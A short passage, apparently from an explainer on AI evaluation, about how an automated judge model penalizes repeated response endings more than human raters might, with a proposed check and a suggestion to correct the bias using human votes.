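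The study did not test whether people react in the same way. Some raters may stop reading once they reach the answer, while others may penalize the repetition as much as the judge does. If people mostly ignore it, the judge will underrate a model that is accurate but often fails to stop. A developer can check by removing the repeated text from a sample of responses and having both the judge and human raters evaluate the original and shortened versions. If the model's win rate changes much more with the judge than with the human raters, repetition explains part of the disagreement.

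A better solution than removing repeated endings before judging is to show the judge exactly what users will see, then correct any remaining bias with a sample of human votes on the same responses. Removing the endings would hide a real fault if users see them too, and Remeli and Hardt did not test this approach.
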